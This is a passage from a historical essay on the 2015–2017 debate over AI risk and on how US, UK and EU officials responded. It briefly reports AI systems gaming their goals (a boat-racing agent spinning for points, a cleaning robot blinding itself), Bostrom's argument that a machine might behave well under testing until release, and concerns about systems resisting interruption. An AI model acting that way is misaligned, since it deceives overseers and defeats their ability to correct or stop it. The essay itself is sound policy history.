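Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the popular AI dystopia confused intelligence with free will, which he considered quite different things. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his view that it "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals and have a will of its own.

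LeCun applied similar reasoning to emotions. He expected some machines to have them, because he regarded emotions as the effect of basic drives and anticipating rewards. But he saw no reason for a machine to be jealous or want to preserve itself unless somebody built that in, and he could not see why anyone would. He thought engineers could build in altruism instead. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Shermer (2017) quotes, wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker thought AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Shermer added that a computer could not "want" to turn the world into paperclips unless it had emotions.

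This objection is strong against Hollywood films and Hawking's BBC answer, which made the danger sound like an evolutionary contest. It is much weaker against Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from motives. He expected a machine to seek survival and resources only as means to whatever goal people gave it. Scott Alexander complained in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that computers not creating their own goals was "exactly the problem".

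Dafoe and Russell wrote that the risk comes from running an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, with results that those people may be unable to predict or reverse. The risk does not require "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". A chess program, for example, protects its king without feeling anything. Metz describes a later case where OpenAI trained a system to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing game. The system collected points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Its behaviour came from a badly chosen goal and not from the destructive drives that LeCun had in mind. But the system did not try to stop anyone from switching it off, and in 2015 the claim that more capable systems would do so was supported only by argument.

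LeCun conceded a good deal with his remark about altruism, because somebody would have to specify altruism precisely enough for a machine to follow, which is one of the problems Russell wanted researchers to solve.

Other critics focused on consciousness. Ng said that most of the people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to sentience. Ramez Naam, the technologist who wrote the Marginal Revolution article, asked who would buy a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. Russell and Tegmark called self-awareness a red herring, since Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. Naam's commercial point is more interesting as a claim about autonomy. Customers want obedient machines, which gives companies a reason to make them, but customers will also pay for machines that can carry out long tasks unsupervised.

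### The cost of alarm

LeCun had a professional reason to dislike exaggeration. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he recalled that AI had gone through several "winters", when money and interest dried up, because people had claimed things they couldn't deliver. This history justifies a fear of broken promises, but it is less relevant to warnings of danger like Musk's, because funders withdrew when AI performed poorly, and he worried that it might work too well.

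The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thought the damage would come from fear of AI. On 30 June 2015 it held a debate, which it advertised in *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015) as a choice between the worries of people like Musk and Gates and the view that these worries were "merely hyperbolic nonsense".

The speakers agreed on much, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), but their guesses at when machines would reach superhuman intelligence ranged from 5 to 150 years. Russell said that whether AI became a threat depended on what people did beforehand, and that it would be hard to give machines the right goals when people could not always agree on values. Nate Soares of MIRI thought AI could be catastrophic if people handled it poorly. Manuela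 Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the benefits to outweigh the risks but wanted more funding for research on building in protections. Even Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening. He worried that too much talk of "doomsday scenarios" could cut off research funding or create a backlash that would halt progress.

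Six months later ITIF was much less polite. It gave an annual Luddite Award to whoever had done the most to "smash the engines of innovation". The Luddites were English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees and invited readers to vote. The nominees included "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on killer robots, states that restricted automatic licence plate readers, and Wyoming for "outlawing citizen science".

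The vote lasted about a month, and in January 2016 ITIF announced that the AI alarmists had come first with 27 per cent. It did not give the number of votes. Only people who chose to answer the think tank's invitation took part, so the result is no guide to public opinion. Atkinson said that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, but had done "a disservice to the public" by demonising AI. He argued that such talk scared policymakers and the public, which would erode support for a technology the economy needed to raise productivity and wages. He acknowledged the irony that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research, including safety research, as Musk.

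Russell and Tegmark had replied on 24 December, while people were still voting. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computing and control theory, had also warned about superhuman machines. If those two, Gates and Musk were Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They argued that safety research aimed to keep AI beneficial so that the field could continue, since an accident like the stock market's "Flash Crash" could damage public confidence and slow progress. They compared the researchers who wanted to ban autonomous weapons with the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without harming their own sciences. They also noted that investment in AI had grown throughout the two years of warnings.

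ACM Ubiquity's February 2016 blog post *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* likened ITIF's prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used between 1975 and 1988 to ridicule government spending, often on research. Critics had blamed those awards for making scientists afraid to take risks, so ITIF was defending innovation with a method that had a reputation for discouraging it. The post also noted that a handful of technology companies provided most of ITIF's funding.

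A deeper problem with Atkinson's argument was that it concerned the effects of the warnings, not whether they were true. If the danger was real, hearing about it might be worth some lost funding. Atkinson did think the danger was very distant, but according to Russell and Tegmark he simply declared this not debatable. ITIF kept to its position and that June published a report on AI "myths" that might inspire fear and so hold back economic growth (ITIF 2016).

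Zuckerberg made a similar complaint in July 2017, soon after Musk's speech to the governors. In a live video, he called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and said that panic could threaten benefits such as self-driving cars and better health care. Musk answered on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

Dafoe and Russell had already rejected this line of argument. They wrote that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. The comparison is a good defence of safety research, which need not delay anything. It is a less complete defence of regulation, because a rule that kept safer cars off the roads for a year could lead to thousands of deaths, though Musk had not proposed such a rule.

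### Harms already here

Ng worried more about jobs. He thought machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers, and at the December 2015 symposium he called unemployment the biggest challenge. LeCun argued that society had got through the job losses that followed the steam engine. Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson replied that technology was now changing much faster. Littman worried about automated traders crashing the economy and power grids overreacting to small fluctuations and blacking out large areas.

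Researchers have continued to rank problems such as malicious use and misinformation above the existential threat. In a more recent British survey, described in RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of AI researchers said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11 per cent were most worried about malicious use, 9 per cent about misinformation and 7 per cent about jobs. These figures cover only each person's greatest worry, so they don't show how many also took the existential threat seriously.

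The research priorities attached to the January letter began with jobs and wages, and the 2015 grants paid for work on taxation and weapons control. This weakens the critics' claim that the warnings drew attention away from present harms. The critics had a better case against newspapers, because killer robots make more exciting stories than unstable power grids.

The most authoritative statement of the critics' view came in September 2016 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had set up at Stanford. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a panel of 17 people considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the panel, and Etzioni and Rodney Brooks were members. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that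 nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. They expected AI to advance gradually, without sudden jumps in technique.

The panel argued that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes could slow the technology or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe. Its members were more concerned about lost jobs, surveillance, biased systems and unequal access to AI. They wanted more technical experts in government and more money for research on AI's social effects. They also wanted to remove legal obstacles to outside testing of companies' systems, such as computer fraud and copyright laws that might deter it. They did not want policymakers to aim simply for "more" or "stricter" regulation.

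The panel went further in one sentence, writing that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Tegmark called this claim controversial in an MIT Technology Review article, reproduced in gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but disputed the implication that there was no long-term risk. Russell had the stronger argument, because a study of city life up to 2030 is a poor basis for deciding what is possible at all.

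### How divided was the field?

Etzioni told the same magazine that the fearmongering was "not based on any data". Later that month he published the results of a survey. On Etzioni's behalf, the AAAI had sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 of its fellows in March 2016 and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. The fellows are researchers with long and distinguished records. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent thought it would never be achieved.

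Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had not asked the experts about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and was astonished to be counted as unworried. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. People who took the subject seriously may have been more likely to reply, but Bostrom's survey, unlike Etzioni's, asked about the threat directly. Three quarters of the fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, which also fits badly with the Stanford panel's sentence about superhuman robots.

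In his response, Etzioni still argued that scientists should judge the risk from data. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Since early 2015, the press had presented the dispute as one between celebrities and experts. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) claimed that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried, but conceded that the difference between panic and caution was a matter of degree. Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (2015) made a similar claim in Fortune. Naam's article in May was mostly quotations from Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng.

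Alexander responded with his own list of ten living researchers, all eminent professors or respected industry scientists, who had publicly said that they expected rapid progress towards superintelligence, saw extreme risks in it, or both. Russell reported that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were privately starting to take the issue very seriously. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago called a machine that could redesign itself an "incredibly dangerous scenario", but expected the first AGI to be safe and a good test bed for later ones. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics, thought machines would surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

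Some people on Alexander's list, such as Moravec, believed in superintelligence without fearing it. Alexander and Naam had both picked names to make a point, so neither list shows how common a view was. But Alexander's was enough to refute the claim that no real expert was worried.

Alexander did not think the field had two camps. The sceptics kept arguing that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, he wrote, and the leading believers agreed on both points. When asked to clarify his position, LeCun said that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for thought, precautionary measures and guidelines, and he compared this with the bioethics panels of the 1970s. Horvitz had told an interviewer that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some investment. According to Alexander, both sides wanted a few bright people to start on the problem,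 without panic or a ban. They still disagreed about how urgent the work was, which depended mostly on whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to prepare later.

Alexander was right that the press had exaggerated the split, but he made the two sides sound closer than they were. He considered bans but left out regulation, which Musk and Altman already wanted and many researchers did not. The disagreement about urgency was also large. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers that he later discussed on Slate Star Codex, 63 per cent thought work on the problem of AI with badly chosen goals was less valuable at that time than work on other problems in the field, 28 per cent thought it equally valuable, and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Etzioni told a conference in March 2018 that worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, and that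 the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers. He was right that few researchers gave the problem priority, but some of the people who worried about it were AI researchers themselves.

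## The response of the United States government

The Obama administration spent much of 2016 studying AI and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on government policy. Officials took up the subject because AI was improving faster than experts had expected and was already helping people drive cars, diagnose patients and set bail. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published their conclusions that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report cited progress in the ImageNet contest, where the best program's error rate had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against about 5 per cent for a person.

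### The consultation

In May 2016 the National Science and Technology Council set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, led it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies took part, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The subcommittee's job was to coordinate federal work on AI, advise on policy and follow the technology's progress in companies, universities and government.

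The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then held five public workshops with universities and other partners between 24 May and 7 July. More than 2,000 people attended. The workshop in Pittsburgh was about safety and control, and Dario Amodei was among the speakers. Several speakers referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper by Amodei and others that uses a cleaning robot as its example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision, and a robot experimenting with ways of mopping might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The officials copied the paper's whole list of such problems into their report.

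Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same workshop that extensive testing was the best protection available. Developers would list the kinds of bad outcome and build specialised tests for them. Moore was talking about the systems of 2016, while Bostrom had argued that tests would fail against a machine clever enough to behave well until its release.

The science office also asked for written comments in June and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints extracts from 14 of them. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics that it considered ready to fund:

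- keeping a system under control when people can rarely check its work
- making sure a system has no incentive to resist interruption
- preventing it from satisfying its instructions in a destructively literal way
- inferring what people want when they do not always act rationally

FLI asked for more public funding for research on safety, ethics and policy that companies and many universities were neglecting. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers begin work on human values before serious problems occurred. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

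In these extracts, none of the safety groups asked for a law. Nate Soares of MIRI advised against "broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI and because the technology could do so much good in the meantime. He suggested incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing. Musk and Altman called for regulation, but the officials did not hear the same from the people who had studied the danger longest.

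The AAAI came closest to requesting rules. It told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence. It was more concerned about systems that already made decisions too fast, or on too large a scale, for people to follow, as in high-speed share trading, and wanted the government to consider limits in such cases. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a mistaken belief that machines could become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". A respondent from the aircraft maker Boeing, however, wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

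### Why officials set superintelligence aside

The officials described the danger fairly, explaining that an intelligence explosion might leave people without control of their future or even drive them extinct. They noted that "influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to these fears, but did not name Musk or anyone else. They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

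One reason was that the officials thought AGI was a long way off. They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would achieve it "for at least decades", and their covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. Researchers had tried for decades to extend specialised programs into general ones, with little success. Experts had also been too optimistic before. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The officials also doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely or even possible, and thought that machines might keep improving gradually even after they surpassed people.

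Other evidence in the same report makes this confidence look excessive. The officials cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, 24 years away. They also cited a review finding that technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than tossing a coin. They reasonably called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but the same uncertainty applied to their own.

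Their other reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and invest in research on longer-term problems. Russell similarly argued that people can support the same research regardless of when they expect AGI.

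The argument works for hiring experts, paying for basic research and following the progress of AI, all of which are useful in either case. It works less well for deciding how much to spend on each, because a government that believed Bostrom would put far more of its research budget into controlling advanced systems. The argument fails for the stricter measures on Altman's list, such as developing advanced AI only on computers without a network connection, because these would be a serious mistake if the fears were groundless. The second reason therefore depended on the first, since the government could safely put off such measures only if it would have time to introduce them later.

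### Existing rules and future milestones

The officials reported that commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice was inadvisable "at this time". They preferred to adapt existing rules, one product at a time. A regulator that already dealt with a risk should first ask whether its existing rules were enough. If new rules would raise costs or slow useful innovation, it should look for ways to ease the burden without reducing safety.

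A federal rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed widespread commercial drone flights for the first time, but only by day, below 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator. The drones had to weigh less than 55 pounds and could not fly over people. The Federal Aviation Administration planned to relax these limits as it gathered evidence about safety.

This is a sensible way to regulate a product that fails often enough to be studied and does limited damage when it fails. It also requires a regulator that is already responsible for the product. The United States had regulators for aircraft and cars, but none for a general-purpose system that a company was still developing in its laboratory, where Altman had expected the danger to begin.

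The officials mainly wanted early warning of AGI. They had asked researchers how the government could tell that it was approaching, and received three kinds of answer. Some would look for success at broader, less structured tasks, for example by a robot that could do all the ordinary cleaning in a house as well as a person. Others would look for a single method that could replace several specialised ones. The rest would watch for solutions to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system uses what it has learned in one task to learn another faster. For example, a program that had learned to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French.

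The officials recommended that Felten's subcommittee keep a list of milestones and report regularly to senior members of the administration. They also wanted the government to watch progress abroad, and companies to tell it when they were likely to reach a milestone soon. Altman had wanted companies to demonstrate their systems to a regulator, but this arrangement relied on them to report voluntarily, even though the officials saw that competition might make laboratories more secretive. The officials did not specify what the government should do once somebody reached a milestone.

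Barack Obama expressed a similar view in an interview that Wired published online on 12 October, the date on the report's covering letter. According to MIT News, he was guest-editing the magazine's November issue and chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. MIRI quotes him as saying that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he had spoken to "folks like Elon Musk" who were concerned about superintelligence, and he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren could "figure it out".

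Obama's comments in the interview partly confirm that Musk had raised the subject with him, although Obama did not mention a request for regulation. They also show how much Obama's approach depended on slow progress. If progress came as suddenly as Altman had warned it might, a benchmark could give a government months rather than decades to act.

### Safety in the research plan

Alongside the report, the administration released the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which set priorities for federally funded research. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of the intelligence agencies' advanced research organisation, led the task force that wrote it. The plan received less press than the report, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2016).

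The task force took long-term safety more seriously than a reader of the main report might expect. One of its seven strategies was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. It warned that the goals people program into a system may not be the ones they intended, because human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions. It also accepted that AI might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement". The task force called for four kinds of research to keep such a system safe: systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals, ways to confine a system while people evaluate it, ways for a system to infer its users' values, and ways to prove that those values would survive when it modified itself.

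These are close to the long-term problems in the paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which the task force cited. Less than two years after the January letter, part of its research agenda had become official policy. But the task force gave these questions a single paragraph, and its two formal recommendations, about coordinating research and studying the AI workforce, committed no money to them. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, more than 100 times the total of the 2015 grants.

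### Was the report too complacent?

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had argued for public control of AI in a 2002 book, thought the officials had badly underestimated AI. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to their remark that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. He thought AI was better compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

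Hibbard worried more about inequality than about extinction. He wrote that human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, but that artificial brains would vary in intelligence as much as buildings and ships vary in size. Rich people could buy more intelligence and use it to become richer. Eventually, ordinary people would be unable to understand the languages that the most intelligent minds used, so they would have no part in the most important decisions.

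Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. US officials had asked only for transparency when state and local governments used federal grants to buy AI for important decisions about individuals, and for voluntary updates from the companies building the most advanced systems. Hibbard admitted that openness might teach "bad guys" to build dangerous AI. He answered that governments should search for powerful AI systems as they already searched for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that secrecy had its own dangers. Volkswagen, for example, had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in software that it protected as a trade secret.

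Hibbard's complaint about the comparison to mobile phones is his weakest, because the comparison comes from a passage about near-term benefits and the same report mentions human extinction. His complaint about transparency is stronger, because the officials wanted early warning of AGI but did not recommend any way to get it from a company that preferred to keep quiet.

The best defence of the report is that hardly anyone had offered the government a strict rule it could adopt. Altman had admitted that nobody knew how to carry out much of his plan, and MIRI had advised against broad regulation. MIRI, which had more reason than most to complain, called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI "reasonable". Bundy (2016) noted in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* that the officials had also consulted widely. But these points defend only the decision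 not to recommend strict limits. The officials could still have proposed that the largest developers report regularly to the government, which would have imposed little burden and required no theory of how to control a superintelligence.

### Congress

On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". It was the first hearing in Congress devoted solely to AI, according to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from his office. In his opening statement Cruz spoke about health care, driverless cars and a forecast that AI could double economic growth by 2035. He stressed the danger that the United States might lose its lead to China, Russia or other countries, which could threaten national security. He did not mention losing control of the technology.

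The senators pressed the witnesses on how to keep the United States ahead of its competitors, The Register (2016) reported. Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, worried about jobs and cited Musk's prediction that robots might take so many that people would depend on the government for a living. "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" he asked, according to Inverse. But CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) noted that the senators seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation.

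Greg Brockman of OpenAI was one of five witnesses, along with Moore and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. He told the senators that Altman and Musk chaired OpenAI, but did not ask for the regulation both men had called for. *Statement of Greg Brockman* supported the administration's plan to follow AI's progress and proposed public contests to measure it, because people found that progress easy to sensationalise. Brockman said developers should consider safety from the start, unlike the builders of the internet, who had added security as an afterthought. He also wanted companies and officials to meet so that companies could learn what the government needed them to monitor.

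He assured the senators that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover", apart from product details. That made monitoring sound easy, but Sutskever had told him in January that OpenAI should become less open over time.

On 20 December 2016, a month before Obama left office, the White House published the administration's last major report on AI, which was about Nelson's question. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* predicted that automation would create new opportunities but disrupt the livelihoods of millions of Americans.

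Members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act in the House and Senate on 12 December 2017, five months after Musk urged the state governors to regulate AI. Senator Maria Cantwell's office, in *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), described it as the first bill of its kind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4625* (2017) and the matching Senate bill would have required the Commerce Department to set up a committee to advise it on AI, but would not have regulated anyone. This was close to the government study of AI that Musk had suggested that summer. ProPublica's *S.2217* (2017) lists no major action on the Senate bill after its introduction, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the House bill as dead.

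By late 2026 Congress had still not created a federal regulator for advanced AI, and states such as California and New York had passed their own laws. The Trump administration opposed state regulation. Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Transcript* that House Democrats criticised the administration's campaign against AI rules in the states and abroad when they questioned Michael Kratsios in January 2026. Kratsios was the director of the White House science office that had run the 2016 workshops.

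## The responses in Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

Politicians in Britain and the European Union went further than the American officials by proposing new public bodies to deal with AI. At the United Nations, diplomats were already discussing whether to restrict autonomous weapons when Hawking, Musk and thousands of others called for a ban in July 2015. Superintelligence came up in all three places, but the proposals for binding rules were about robots and weapons.

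### Britain

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the government's science policy, began an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. It had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, but the government could not produce one.

Nicola Blackwood, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened the first hearing by quoting Musk's warning about "summoning the demon", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, testified that day. In June Blackwood and two colleagues visited DeepMind, questioned Suleyman and Hassabis, and heard that ethics and safety "must be paramount". The committee's note of the visit does not mention DeepMind's oversight board. Its final report lists the board as an example of companies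 setting up their own ethical frameworks, but does not address who was on it.

Bostrom's institute, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project jointly asked for a "Warnock-style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s, and Parliament later created a regulator that still licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. The innovation foundation Nesta wanted a commission with powers like those of a former royal commission on pollution. Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, thought AI would probably eventually need something like the Civil Aviation Authority. The trade association techUK warned that regulating too much at that stage could stifle innovation, and the roboticist Rob Buckingham wanted to wait for more information about what the problems were.

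The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the date on the White House report's covering letter. The MPs judged it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Its members would include engineers, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, and people from industry, charities and the public. The commission would draw up principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression".

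That last phrase was broad enough to cover limits on AGI, although the MPs did not say so. They gave the commission no power to inspect a laboratory or delay a project. The comparison with Warnock's inquiry was fair, because that inquiry had also been purely advisory, but the inquiry's influence came from the law that followed.

The MPs gave Hawking's warning one sentence of their report. In an introductory paragraph on whether general AI was possible, they quoted his statement that dismissing intelligent machines would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". They then turned to jobs, skills, bias, privacy and liability. They also mentioned some research on long-term control, including DeepMind's work with Oxford on a "kill switch", which was meant to let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. When the report came out, the interim chair,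 Tania Mathias, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars* (Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016)). Her main complaint was that the government had no strategy for skills or for AI's social and ethical problems.

The government published its reply on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. By then, two national academies were reviewing how Britain should govern the use of data, and the Royal Society (2016) had mentioned this project in its response to the MPs. The project's chairs, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to establish the best principles and "the soundest regulation" (Royal Society, 2017). The government promised to take advice but never set up the standing commission at the Turing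 Institute.

The British government created other advisory bodies instead. In December 2017 the business minister Claire Perry told Parliament that the government was forming an AI Council, to coordinate AI across the country, and a centre for data ethics. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did some of what the MPs had wanted. But the idea for the council came from a review called "Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK", a title that suggests growing the industry was a government priority.

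Ministers usually spoke of AI as something to support. In April 2016 the science minister, Jo Johnson, answered a question about machine learning by pointing to nearly 150 research and training grants (UKPOL's *Adam Afriyie* (2016)). In March 2018, the day after Hawking died, a parliamentarian asked which officials assessed the "level of threat" from AI. The digital minister, Margot James, replied that the new Office for AI and the departments and regulators responsible for each sector all had a role in protecting the public. A month later a House of Lords committee on AI set superintelligence aside more explicitly, judging the real risks and opportunities to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, quoted this and objected that the Lords might be missing "the existential risk in the room".

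### The European Union

The European Parliament cannot formally propose a law. It can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so, and the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons, as EUbusiness explained. The Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted the Commission to propose a law on robots. It had set up a working group in 2015, and on 31 May 2016 its rapporteur, the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux, presented a first draft.

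Delvaux's draft, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), contained one of the strongest statements about superintelligence in any official document of the time. The draft, which requested legislation, repeated Bostrom's argument almost unchanged. It warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could challenge their ability to control what they had made, and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

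The committee removed the stronger warning in Delvaux's draft. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee sent to the full Parliament in January, mentions only a possibility that AI could surpass people "in the long-term". A comparison of the draft with the final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), shows that members also weakened most of Delvaux's practical proposals.

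| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing people | Possible within a few decades, with a risk to human control and survival | Possible in the long term |
| European agency for robotics and AI | The Parliament calls for one | The Commission should consider one |
| Registration of advanced robots | Needed, on criteria the Commission would set | Needed only for some categories of robot |
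| Liability for damage | Strict liability as the rule | The Commission should choose between strict liability and "risk management" |
| Legal status for robots | An option to study, with rights and obligations | An option to study for the long run, with no mention of rights |

Liability was the main subject. Under a 1985 directive, someone injured by a product had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But a robot that learns from experience might hurt someone even if it had no defect when it left the factory. Strict liability would solve this by requiring the injured person to prove only that the damage occurred and that the robot caused it. Under the risk management approach, whoever had been best able to reduce the risk would pay, whether or not they had been negligent.

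The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund for cases that insurance did not cover. Each robot's registration number would let an injured person look up its fund. Makers and owners who paid into a fund might get a limit on their liability in return.

The most controversial idea was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for making good any damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons, but they have people who can lose money or their jobs when the company causes harm. If a robot's liability were limited to its fund, its manufacturer might have less reason to make it safe. The Parliament accepted that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and AI urged the Commission to reject electronic personhood.

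Although members cut the sentence about survival, they asked for more to be done about long-term risk than Delvaux had. She had wanted research programmes with quick checks on their results. In the resolution, members called instead for research into "the possible long-term risks and opportunities" of AI. They also considered it essential that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times", but attached no test or sanction to this principle. The charter annexed to Delvaux's draft was voluntary but more practical. It told designers to build in "kill switches" and to make robots' actions reversible where possible.

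The financial proposals were more contentious. Delvaux had invited member states to consider a basic income seriously, and the committee's text suggested examining a tax on robots' work. Neither idea is in the resolution, which the Parliament passed on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions (European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*). The centre-right EPP, the largest group, said that day that the civil law had to adapt "in order to boost innovation and creativity", before mentioning liability and ethics (EPP Group's *AI*, 2017).

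Carlos Moedas, the European commissioner for research, called the text a crucial report and pointed to the Commission's existing work, above all Sparc, its robotics partnership with industry (The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*). The Commission chose to review existing liability law first, and it never proposed making robots electronic persons or creating an agency for robotics.

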